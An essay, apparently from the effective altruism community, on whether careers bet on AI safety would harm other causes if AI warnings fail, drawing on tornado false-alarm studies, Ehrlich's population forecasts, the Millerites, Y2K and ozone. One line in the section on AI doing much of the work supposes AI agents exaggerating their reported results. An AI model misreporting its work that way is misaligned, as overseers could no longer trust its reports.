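*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that credentials, networks and reputation in a specialism make it psychologically and professionally hard to leave. It also warns of confirmation bias (giving too much weight to evidence for what one already believes) and the sunk-cost fallacy (carrying on because of what one has already put in). These claims are plausible, but the post presents them as opinion and has no data on how often these problems occur in AI safety.

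Staying isn't always a fallacy, either. With the values in the break-even model, a newcomer making a permanent choice should choose AI if p is above 0.2. A veteran who could do only 1 unit of good elsewhere should stay as long as p is above 0.1. If p is 0.15, these veterans should stay and newcomers should go elsewhere. A student would then be wrong to conclude that the field must still be worth joining because respected researchers are staying in it.

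Leaving AI safety may also mean losing friends. One MATS alumnus called the fellowship the most significant event of their life, apart from reading a series of essays. Another said that being in the community made them more likely to direct big life decisions towards AI safety.

Loss of status can also make people reluctant to switch, since someone who manages a team in AI safety might have to start in biosecurity as a junior. On the community's forum, one person recalled interviewers asking why they had left a job with a grander title, and another had been told they seemed overqualified. A third blamed employers for offering experienced professionals the same jobs as new graduates. If so, other causes could remove some of the reluctance by making better use of what people already know.

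According to one member who works outside AI, many people in other causes agree that AI is the most important current issue but don't plan to start over in a new field. They have doctorates, jobs and contacts in their own fields, often because they followed the community's advice of a decade ago. If they won't move to AI, which has plenty of money and prestige, it seems optimistic to expect AI specialists to move quickly to causes with less of both.

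### Flexible skills or specialist ones

80,000 Hours has changed its advice on how far people should prepare for a career change. It used to promote "flexible career capital", meaning skills and credentials that are useful in many jobs. It now says this encouraged people to choose generic, prestigious options such as consulting and software engineering instead of becoming experts in the most pressing problems. For a time, its career guide recommended broad skills while its 2017 annual report favoured narrow ones, and a forum user complained about the inconsistency. Its article on coordination suggests specialising one or two steps further, for example by spending several more years learning a specialist skill, though the organisation isn't sure exactly how far people should go.

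One argument for specializing is that members of a community can rely on each other, so a group of experts will achieve more than a group of people who all keep their options open. But this argument was made for experts in many different subjects, with the expectation that the community would need almost every academic discipline in the long term. Anthropologists, for example, helped to fight Ebola because they understood the burial practices that were spreading it. That variety gives the community a hedge. If most new specialists choose AI, the community gets the productivity of experts but much less of the variety.

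Even within AI, the right amount of specialisation depends on how confident someone is in the assessment of AI risk. Suppose that if the assessment is right, a narrow specialist does 10 units of good and someone with broader skills does 7. If it is wrong, both move to another cause, where someone who had specialised in it from the start would do 2 units. The narrow specialist does 30% as much good there as that person (t = 0.3), and the person with broader skills does 90% as much (t = 0.9). The narrow specialist then does more good in expectation if the probability p that the assessment is right is above about 0.29, and the person with broader skills does more below that. At p = 0.05, the person with broader skills still does 2.06 units in expectation, slightly more than someone who chose the other specialism from the start. People with doubts about AI risk may not need to avoid the field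 if they choose jobs in it that teach general skills.

### If AI does much of the work

Machine learning engineering ranks high in the table of transferable assets, but AI agents may soon do much of it if they keep improving as they have at OpenAI. Deciding which experiments are worth running and noticing when an agent's reported results are exaggerated will probably stay valuable for longer. So will officials' trust and work that has to be done in a clinic or laboratory.

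Savings might even become more useful. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* suggests that once AI can do nearly any intellectual work, money will achieve more than people trying to compete with AI, which is an argument for earning to give. The post concedes that even a large fortune might not buy much influence by then.

AI could also make it easier to switch causes. With an AI assistant that can explain virology, a former AI researcher could contribute to biosecurity sooner. But everyone else would have the same assistant, so a talent for learning quickly would be less of an advantage. A biosecurity group might also not need another researcher.

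The best fallback depends on what the community was wrong about. If AI progress stalls, companies will still need people who can write software. If AI keeps improving but proves easy to control, coding skills could lose their value just as safety researchers need them to find other work. Someone who wants a fallback that works in both cases would probably gain more from a year of managing people or working in government than from another year of coding.

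## What other causes lose if AI warnings do not come true

Suppose Nora, the young doctor in earlier examples, took the malaria job, and years later AI has caused no catastrophe. Her programme could still lose a donor through reputational spillover, because its best-known backers had warned about AI and the donor no longer trusts them.

80,000 Hours counts reputation as part of "community capital", the community's potential to have an impact in future. It wants members to consider how their choices affect that potential.

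If the warnings do not come true, the community will depend more on its other causes. Suppose 1,000 people would each do one unit of good, but the 200 who work on AI achieve nothing because the shared assessment was wrong. The other 800 people then produce all of the community's remaining 800 units. If the resulting distrust makes their work 10% less effective, the community loses another 80 units. At 25%, it loses another 200, as much as it lost on AI.

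### How distrust could spread

| What the causes share | Most exposed | Best protected |
|---|---|---|
| A name | Groups and conferences that recruit people under the name "effective altruism" | Charities that governments and the public know by their own names |
| Leaders | New causes with few other advocates, such as shrimp welfare | Fields with well-known leaders of their own |
| Donors | Farm animal groups that rely on the community's largest funder | Health programmes that governments pay for |
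| A method | Work on pandemics and nuclear war, where success is hard to observe | Charities with measured results |

A commenter on the forum post *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* points out that global health and animal welfare existed before effective altruism, whereas AI safety developed within it. Another commenter roughly estimates that the community spent $400 million on global health in 2021, when health aid worldwide came to nearly $70 billion. By those figures, the community provided about 0.6% of the total, so distrust of the community could hardly affect malaria funding in general, though it could seriously harm a charity that relies on the community's donors.

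People in global health can also do their work outside the community. The commenter with the spending estimate had met some at the community's conferences who weren't sure they still belonged there. If failed AI warnings made the community's name embarrassing, health charities could stop using it with little harm to their patients. The community would then lose the members with the best evidence that its approach works.

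Leaders and donors matter more for small causes. MacAskill, for example, has urged the community to focus on the transition to AGI, so critics could hold a failed forecast against anything else he recommends. That would do little harm to a field with hundreds of other advocates. A large funder that kept giving to animal welfare could protect the cause from public opinion, but if the funder's own staff lost confidence in their judgement, few others could replace the money.

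Other causes may lose support because donors distrust the community's methods. This reason is the hardest to dismiss, because the distrust may be justified. If the community overestimated AI risk by relying on a few experts' guesses about an event with no precedent, donors should also re-examine the community's estimates for engineered pandemics. They have much less reason to doubt bed nets, which researchers have tested in trials.

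Even measured results can need explaining. In the World Health Organization's African region, malaria cases fell from 370 per 1,000 people at risk in 2000 to 226 in 2019, but were still 223 in 2022. A hostile reader could call the flat years after 2019 a failure. Harnes, a member of the community's forum, argues that funding for prevention had stalled since 2010 and that just keeping deaths constant was an achievement. That defence seems reasonable, but a donor who already distrusts the community may not listen to it.

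### What false alarms do to the next warning

Weather warnings are useful evidence of how people react to false alarms, because so many of them are false. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in an area's false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that are false) increases expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. Because the study compares areas, it can't show whether any particular victim had ignored a warning.

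Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events and asked what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). The odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. The response rate was only 11%, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

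A larger survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. This may be partly because the survey mostly compared places with many false alarms to places with even more. The average false-alarm ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false.

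People also seem to underestimate how often warnings are false. The southeastern respondents guessed 39%, less than half the true figure. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% said they would be more critical. Their main emotions were relief and gratitude.

LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015) controlled the number of false alarms in an experiment where participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night, with advice from a computer. The experiment had 354 participants, according to Newswise's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Participants trusted the advice less, and followed it less often, when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. The effect was moderate,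 and telling people the probability of freezing improved compliance more than reducing the false alarms did.

A false alarm may damage trust in the people who raised it more than it changes people's behavior. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes interviews with 271 residents of the South Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996. The governor ordered evacuations for both, but both came ashore in North Carolina. The share of these residents who left rose from 42% for the first storm to 60% for the second, and few mentioned false alarms as a reason to stay next time. The second storm was stronger, which could have hidden some loss of trust. Yet Dow reports a significant drop in officials' credibility. Only 6–8% of respondents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, against 15–18% for The Weather Channel. It is hard to know how much of that gap was new without interviews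 from before the storms.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found a similar link in a large regional survey. People who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

So false alarms probably do some harm, though the evidence on behaviour is mixed. If people react to AI as the South Carolina residents reacted to hurricanes, they might keep worrying about AI but stop getting their information from the community. That would hurt the community's other causes even if it did little harm to AI safety.

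### How far AI resembles the weather

A tornado warning usually proves right or wrong within an hour, and forecasters who lose trust in one storm can regain it in the next. The community can't regain trust that quickly with warnings of AI catastrophe, which has never happened and might take decades to rule out. Heeding a tornado warning also takes only half an hour in the basement, while slowing AI development could cost companies billions of dollars and would give them a strong reason to publicise every false alarm. Both differences suggest that a failed AI warning would do more damage than a failed tornado warning. However, people can forget a vague warning about the next few decades without noticing that it failed.

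The larger gap is that these studies measured how people respond to the next storm. A better parallel for Nora's donor would be a family who ignored flood warnings because tornado warnings had been wrong. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study of the harm that forecasts can do, comes closer. One interviewee feared that a few bad forecasts lead people to dismiss reliable ones, because all forecasts "get tarred with the same brush". This is an informed opinion, but the study did not measure how often it happens.

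### Four kinds of unfulfilled warning

| Kind of warning | Example | What follows if the event hasn't happened |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction with a date | The *AI 2027* team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. | The team was wrong, if the year ends and nobody slowed down. |
| A prediction with no date | AI will one day escape human control. | Nothing yet, and perhaps nothing ever. |
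| A probability | The median leader in the February 2026 survey saw a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. | Very little, because the forecast gave a 75% chance that it wouldn't happen. |
| A danger averted | A company fixes a dangerous flaw because specialists warned about it. | The warning worked. |

80,000 Hours calls it "plausible" that companies will develop AGI within the next decade. That gives a rough date but only a vague probability, since one reader might take "plausible" to mean 10% and another 60%. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2036, 80,000 Hours could fairly say that it never predicted AGI by then, but many readers will remember a prediction anyway.

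Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down. Much of the public sees even weather warnings differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few thought forecasters had lied to them.

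Misremembering how confident a forecast was can matter more than the forecast itself. Suppose a donor is 70% sure that the community has a reliable method for judging rare catastrophes. The community gives a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by a certain date, and none occurs. If the method is reliable, the chance of no catastrophe was 75%. If it is unreliable, suppose the real danger was tiny and the chance of no catastrophe was 99%. The donor's confidence in the method should then drop from 70% to 64%. But if the donor remembers the community as having been 90% sure of a catastrophe, the same calculation lowers it to 19%.

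The defence that a warning was only a probability can also be too convenient, because someone who gives every disaster a 25% chance never has to admit a mistake. The test is whether, across many such forecasts, about a quarter came true. AI safety doesn't yet have enough settled forecasts about catastrophes for this test, though it has plenty about the speed of progress.

A warning is even harder to defend when the danger was averted, since people would have to know what would have happened without the warning. The Y2K computer bug is the best-known case. If AI safeguards prevent harm, donors could conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary and punish the community despite its success.

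### Warning and being wrong, or staying quiet

When 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI in 2025, Harnes asked whether it had considered what would happen if AI were to "plateau at impressive but clearly non-transformative capabilities". He thought the all-in strategy could then affect the organisation's credibility for years. Another commenter asked what the community's reputation would gain if it had correctly identified the biggest cause ever, and suspected that fear of looking foolish had been holding back the community's work on AI.

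One staff member accepted that the organisation's reputation might suffer if AI progressed slowly, but said slow progress would be better for the world, though worse for the organisation's impact. Another expected that many people would have to admit they were wrong if progress plateaued, but didn't want to hide their own beliefs for the sake of reputation. In reply to a different critic, 80,000 Hours listed the risks of not focusing more on AI, including failing to communicate its views faithfully.

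Nobody in the exchange put numbers on it. Suppose a loud warning costs A units of trust if AI stalls, silence costs B units if it doesn't, and neither costs anything otherwise. If q is the chance of a stall, warning costs qA on average and silence costs (1 − q)B. Warning is then better for the community's reputation when

q < B / (A + B)

| Assumption | A | B | Warning is better if the chance of a stall is below |
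|---|---|---|---|
| Only 80,000 Hours' own reputation counts | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| A failed warning hurts other causes as much again | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| As above, but silence is three times as damaging | 8 | 12 | 60% |

The effects on other causes weaken the case for warning about AI, because those causes share more in the losses if the warnings are wrong than in the gains if they are right. A donor might distrust a malaria charity because its backers were wrong about AI, but would be less likely to give the charity more money because its backers were right.

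Some evidence suggests that silence can do more damage than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts missed eruptions, such as Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, with the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe (which the article places in Saint Vincent). The failures to warn led to lasting criticism, but people later judged the evacuation justified even though the feared eruption never came. An interviewee in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* gave a financial example, recalling that when the 2008 crisis hit, shops were still selling a book in which Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, expected no recession for 50 years.

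But the agencies that failed to warn were responsible for monitoring volcanoes, and Greenspan had offered reassurance. A career adviser that kept covering many causes would have had no such duty and given no such reassurance, and few people would remember in 2040 what it had left out. B is therefore probably smaller for 80,000 Hours than the volcano cases suggest, at least among the general public. Community members who expected it to speak up might be less forgiving.

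The value of q depends on when people decide that the warning has failed. AI seems unlikely to stall outright soon, but if donors lose patience in 2033, the median forecast in the leaders' survey implies about a 50% chance that the warning will look wrong. That is above the 33% threshold in the second row. The chance is much lower if people wait until 2045. AI that changes many jobs without reaching AGI would probably make them more patient.

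These figures cover only trust. If the AI work does far more good than the lost trust would have done, warning is right even above the threshold.

They also assume a single warning, although the community gives many. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, model an audience that follows fewer warnings as false alarms increase. To illustrate, suppose following a warning means giving up 1 unit of value and prevents a disaster that would destroy 20. Following it gains 9 units on average when the chance of disaster is 50%, and 1 unit when the chance is 10%. Suppose there is one danger of each kind, and people follow 90% of warnings if they hear only about the larger danger, but 70% if they hear about both. Warning only about the larger danger then gains 8.1 units on average, and warning about both gains 7. Each warning is worth following, but warning about the smaller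 danger makes people less likely to follow the warning about the larger one.

This is a reason to raise alarms sparingly when the evidence is weak, such as a frightening result from a single test of an AI model. Such restraint partly conflicts with what 80,000 Hours' staff want to do, which is tell readers what they really think. Stating the probability would reduce the conflict, because readers could then hear about a 10% danger without mistaking it for a 50% one.

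### Would people connect the warnings with effective altruism?

The American public is currently receptive to warnings about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll included in a comparison by Our World in Data, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

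Politicians are more divided. In September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," according to the Associated Press. By November, Bloomberg reported, he was telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, while still opposing robust regulation. If AI stalls, anyone who called the danger a hoax can easily claim to have been right, whatever probability the community had assigned to it.

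But these polls measure concern about AI, not whom people would blame if that concern turned out to be misplaced. When nearly three quarters of adults share a worry, a small movement may not stand out for having been wrong. Even some people interested in AI safety don't associate it with effective altruism. One commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* met someone at a 2023 effective altruism conference who had already finished an AI safety fellowship when somebody suggested going, and who only then learned that the conference would cover AI safety. One anecdote is very weak evidence, but it suggests that the link is less obvious to outsiders than members may assume.

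The people most likely to connect failed AI warnings with the movement's other causes are large donors, journalists who cover the movement, and students deciding whether to join it. They are so few that a national poll would hardly show it if they changed their minds. But a farm animal group with one main donor could lose most of its budget if that donor did.

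## Past movements that organised around one predicted catastrophe

People rarely give up anything important because of a tornado warning, so research on weather forecasts can't show what becomes of those who do. Movements that organised around one predicted catastrophe are a better guide. A past movement resembles a community that bets its careers on AI if it passes three tests:

1. Members committed careers, savings or something else that was hard to get back.
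2. They did so because of one forecast that they shared.
3. People now know whether the forecast was right.

Few historical cases pass all three tests. In four of the six cases below, the catastrophe didn't happen as predicted. The other two warnings turned out to be right, and they are included because a list of only failures would make any forecast look foolish.

| Case | Forecast | What people committed | What happened |
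|---|---|---|---|
| Population movement | Hundreds of millions of people will starve in the 1970s. | Mostly time and money, though some people chose to have fewer children or none | Famines killed a few million people that decade. |
| Millerites | Christ will return on 22 October 1844. | Property, crops and savings | Nothing visible |
| Dorothy Martin's group | A great flood will devastate North America on 21 December 1954. | One leading member's job, and several people's reputations | No flood |
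| Year 2000 problem | Computers will fail on a large scale around 1 January 2000. | Hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly from companies and governments | Scattered and mostly minor failures |
| Ozone depletion | Chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators will thin the ozone layer. | A small number of scientific careers | Scientists found a hole over Antarctica, and governments phased the chemicals out. |
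| Pandemic preparedness | A severe pandemic will come, at an unknown date. | Careers in a small field | Covid-19 |

The Millerites gave up the most, but they relied on a reading of scripture, which is nothing like the evidence about AI. The computer experts who warned about the Y2K bug in 1999 had technical evidence, but their employers paid most of the cost.

### The population movement

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The same year, he and two others founded Zero Population Growth (ZPG), which campaigned for Americans to have about two children each, enough to replace themselves.

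ZPG had roughly 35,000 members at its peak in the early 1970s. Most gave only dues and some of their time, so the movement only partly meets the first test. But some supporters decided to have one child or none, and by the time the forecast had clearly failed, many of them would have been too old to reverse that decision.

Terrible famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia and other countries in the 1970s, but they killed about a hundredth as many people as Ehrlich had predicted. Farmers grew far more food, thanks to new varieties of wheat and rice and more fertiliser and irrigation. The world's population growth rate was already close to its peak when the book came out, and it has fallen ever since. The population itself has grown from about 3.5 billion to over 8 billion.

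By the late 1970s ZPG had lost most of its members. American fertility had dropped below the replacement level in 1972, and many members probably felt that their own country had solved the problem. The decline began too early for the failed forecast to explain it. Falling membership is therefore poor evidence that people have noticed a mistake, since a movement can also shrink because it seems to have won.

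Ehrlich's best-known public defeat was a bet with the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity would keep raw materials cheap. Simon challenged him to pick any that would become scarcer. In September 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides agreed on a $1,000 basket with $200 of each. Whoever was wrong would pay the change in the basket's price over ten years, after inflation. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that time, yet all five metals became cheaper. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost about 58% of its value.

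All five metals became cheaper, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because metal prices tend to rise and fall together with the world economy. If each metal had an even chance of becoming cheaper, all five would do so about 3% of the time if their prices were independent, and half the time if they always moved together. Economists who later re-ran the bet over the ten-year periods of the twentieth century found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Simon was therefore partly lucky about metals, though he was right about famine, which the bet didn't measure.

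Governments did the worst damage. In 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, and officials soon had sterilisation quotas to meet. Some withheld pay, licences or ration cards from people who refused. Doctors sterilised about 8 million people in 1976–77, most of them men. China introduced its one-child policy a few years later and kept it until 2015, at times enforcing it with forced abortions.

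American campaigners helped persuade governments and foreign donors that there was an emergency. They do not deserve all the blame, since ZPG ran neither programme and India had been promoting birth control since 1952. In his book, Ehrlich also defended a proposal to sterilise all Indian men with three or more children, calling it coercion in a good cause.

Voters voted out Gandhi's government in 1977, and sterilisations fell by almost 90% within a year. Much of that fall came from the end of coercion, but voluntary family planning also suffered because people had learned to fear the clinics. Officials had used the service to hurt people, and the resulting reputational spillover deprived women who wanted contraception of help.

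The earlier arithmetic assumed that AI safety work does no good if the shared assessment is wrong. The population movement shows that such work could also do harm. If mistaken AI work did 1 unit of harm in the earlier example with linear returns, the assessment would need about an 18% chance of being right, instead of 10%, for AI work to be the better choice. Technical research on how models behave seems unlikely to do that much harm. Emergency powers or a state monopoly on advanced AI, adopted because of a false alarm, could do much more harm.

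Environmentalism suffered surprisingly little at first. The Sierra Club, a conservation organisation, had helped to publish Ehrlich's book, and population was a prominent theme of the first Earth Day in 1970. The United States still passed many of its most important environmental laws in the next few years. The damage came later, as many environmental groups stopped discussing population and the activists who continued increasingly argued about immigration. A former ZPG president founded a group to restrict immigration, and Sierra Club members fought bitterly over the subject in a 1998 vote. Critics of climate policy still bring up Ehrlich to suggest that environmental scientists always exaggerate.

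Ehrlich kept his post at Stanford. He won the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology, in the year he lost the bet, and the Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2012. He continued to defend the book's central message until his death in March 2026. His colleagues apparently judged him on his research rather than on his forecasts of famine, while much of the public judged him on the forecasts. ZPG also survived, broadening its work and changing its name to Population Connection in 2002. It had revenue of nearly $15 million in 2021.

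### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. He took a prophecy of 2,300 days to mean 2,300 years and counted from a Persian decree of 457 BC. When his followers pressed him for a more exact date, he settled on the year ending on 21 March 1844. That date passed, as did a revised one in April. Miller admitted his error but still believed the end was near. In August another preacher, Samuel Snow, reworked the calculation and arrived at 22 October.

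Historians often put the number of followers at 50,000 or more. American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* (2026) reports that as October approached, many gave away or abandoned their property and some left their crops to rot. Others kept working and suffered little more than embarrassment.

Some of Miller's followers had already given up other causes. Joseph Bates, a retired sea captain, had helped to found temperance and anti-slavery societies before he spent his savings on spreading Miller's message. When friends asked why he no longer came to their meetings, he said that preparing for the Second Coming took all his time, and that anyone who accepted the doctrine would have to oppose drink and slavery anyway. People now argue similarly that a good outcome with AI would take care of other problems too. The argument is good if the forecast is right, but otherwise the other causes lose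 a worker for nothing. Miller's forecast was wrong, and American slavery lasted another 21 years after the date he predicted.

After 22 October, crowds jeered at believers in the street, and mobs attacked several of their meetings. Most of Miller's followers were completely disillusioned, according to Christian History Institute's *American Adventism*, and Miller died in 1849, discredited and almost forgotten. Some followers returned to their old churches, others kept setting new dates, and a substantial number joined the Shakers, a sect that lived communally.

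A few decided that they had been right about the date but wrong about the event. On the morning after the disappointment, a farmer named Hiram Edson came to believe that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven, which nobody on earth could have seen. The small group that accepted this idea grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church, founded in 1863 with about 3,500 members. Bates was one of its leaders. The church now has more than 20 million members and runs a large network of hospitals and schools.

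The new church's survival is weak evidence that a movement can recover from almost any mistake, because even if every founding member had been a Millerite, they would have made up only about 7% of a movement of 50,000. The church survived by adopting a belief that no observation could disprove, and it took up health and education as causes in their own right. Neither change would have helped a farmer who had no harvest in the winter of 1844.

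Revising a forecast is not in itself a bad sign, but a date that gets more exact without new evidence is a good reason for suspicion, in AI forecasting as in any other subject. The *AI 2027* team has moved its dates in both directions as new measurements of AI models came in. Snow had no new measurements in August 1844, only a new way of reading the same texts, and his more precise date produced more commitment than the vaguer one it replaced.

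### Do believers double down?

Many people expect a group to become more fervent when its prophecy fails, largely because of *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens had warned her of a flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. The psychologists and their paid observers secretly joined the group. According to the book, the members avoided publicity before the date. When no saucer came, Martin said she had received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and the members rushed to tell the newspapers. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people who have given up a lot for a belief find it painful to admit that it was false, so they look for ways to keep it, such as persuading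 others to share it.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, one of its leading members, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and he lost his job at a university health centre for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively. The group dissolved soon after the flood failed to come. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick anyone up, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings contain no defence of the prophecy.

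The researchers had also interfered with the group they were observing. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he dismissed Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and said of himself that he had given up just about everything, adding, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. It was only after this that Martin wrote the message that supposedly showed how belief survives.

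In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, partly defends the book. He accepts that the study had ethical problems but thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs in general. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column by researchers who study cognitive dissonance theory, replies to similar criticism in the press. It points out that Festinger never predicted that beliefs would always intensify or stay intensified, and that thousands of later experiments have tested the theory by other means. In one, Christians who believed an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later became more certain that he was.

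Both sides could be right, because they are arguing about different things. Dissonance may well be real in individuals even if this group is a bad example of it. Kelly counts only belief in the specific prophecy as persistence, while Gulyas counts the wider set of beliefs behind it. The choice of standard would matter just as much for AI. If someone expected AGI by 2030 and it didn't arrive, but they kept working on AI safety with a later date in mind, their belief would have collapsed by Kelly's standard but survived by Gulyas's.

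Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, concludes that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group. Earlier reviews had found that most groups survive, but Kelly argues that those reviews suffered from survivorship bias, since scholars can easily study a church that still exists and may never hear of one that broke up. Kelly reports that of the five examples of survival in one influential review, two groups had disintegrated immediately, one had lost a great many members, and nobody can verify what became of another.

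Groups that based their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on a leader's personal revelations. The Millerites fit this pattern, since they could give up Miller's arithmetic without giving up Christianity. Effective altruists could similarly give up a forecast about AI and keep the idea of using evidence to help others. People who joined AI safety without an interest in effective altruism would have less to fall back on.

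### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. This problem became known as Y2K. By 1998 governments and companies feared that payrolls, power stations and aircraft systems would fail at around the same time. A minority expected society to collapse and stored food and water.

Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* puts British spending on Y2K at about £20 billion. The United States spent more than $100 billion, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news article reprinted by the Cult Education Institute. Some estimates of worldwide spending were as high as US$500 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) gives a figure of nearly £400 billion, then worth over US$600 billion.

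Very little happened on the night itself. Scientific American mentions satellites that blinked on and off and trains that stopped for a few minutes. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* reports that a US spy satellite was out of action for a few days. In one of the most serious known failures, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

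After 26 years, people still disagree about whether little went wrong at Y2K because the repairs worked or because most of them were unnecessary. The best evidence comes from places that had repaired much less.

Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italy repaired only its critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and some Western governments made plans to evacuate diplomats from Eastern Europe. All these places were fine, as were most of America's 23 million small businesses, although surveys had shown that many weren't ready. Over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults before the new year, and the public had noticed virtually none of them. Quiggin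 concludes that most organisations could have waited for things to break and then fixed them.

Defenders of the repairs have several replies. The CFO notes that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping with failures. Computer Weekly disputes the claim that Italy's government spent only £1.6 million, because that figure covered only the running of its co-ordinating body. Many countries may also have done a lot of work in the final months, with help from those that started early. The Pentagon admitted that it might have overestimated the danger abroad by assuming that other countries used computers the way American businesses did.

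Quiggin accepts that low dependence on computers could explain the result in very poor countries, but not in Italy. He asks why, if Italy had copied other countries' solutions, Australia couldn't have waited and done the same. That is a fair question for any one country, but they couldn't all have waited for another to go first.

His other argument is about timing. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year. Since no critical system failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That inference is a little too strong. Even if the expected number for 1999 had been three, there was a 5% chance of seeing none, and Gartner's proportions would imply five or six critical failures from 1 January 2000 onwards. Engineers were also repairing the most important systems during 1999, which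 partly explains the lack of failures. But the lack of failures was still strong evidence against a general collapse, and it should have led managers to cut back on less important repairs.

Few managers advised waiting, because carrying on was safer for each of them. Someone who advised waiting would take the blame for any failure, and in the United States their company might face a lawsuit. Someone who spent too much could say afterwards that the spending had worked. This produced a correlated error, even though each manager's choice could be reasonable. Quiggin's *Y2K*, a later restatement of the sceptics' case, makes an exception only for critical systems that depend on exact timing.

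People who knew the technology well also overestimated the danger of the Y2K bug. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows observed that programmers, engineers and chief executives had all taken the scare very seriously and been wrong about how critical the flaw was. They understood the bug but underestimated how well organisations cope with small failures, which happen all the time. AI researchers could likewise be right about what models can do and wrong about how companies and governments will respond.

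The dispute over Y2K might have ended long ago if anyone had collected the right evidence. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its official report on the programme was 17 pages long and did not analyse costs and benefits. If governments had left a random tenth of their unimportant systems unrepaired, they would have learned, at little risk, how often the bug caused trouble.

The people who worked on Y2K fared well afterwards. Within months, governments closed programmes they had expected to run for years. The boom in new equipment gave way to a slump, but most programmers moved on to other work. They had been paid throughout, and their skills were useful elsewhere. Some organisations credited their Y2K plans with helping them respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

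### Ozone: a warning that was right

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break up in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so thinning it would cause more skin cancer. Manufacturers disputed the theory for years. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but by 1984 official American estimates of the eventual ozone loss had fallen to 2–4%, and the problem seemed less urgent.

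In 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had dropped by more than a third. Nobody had predicted a hole there. Researchers later found that reactions on the surface of polar ice clouds were speeding up the damage. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and later tightened the agreement into a near-total ban. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about the 2060s.

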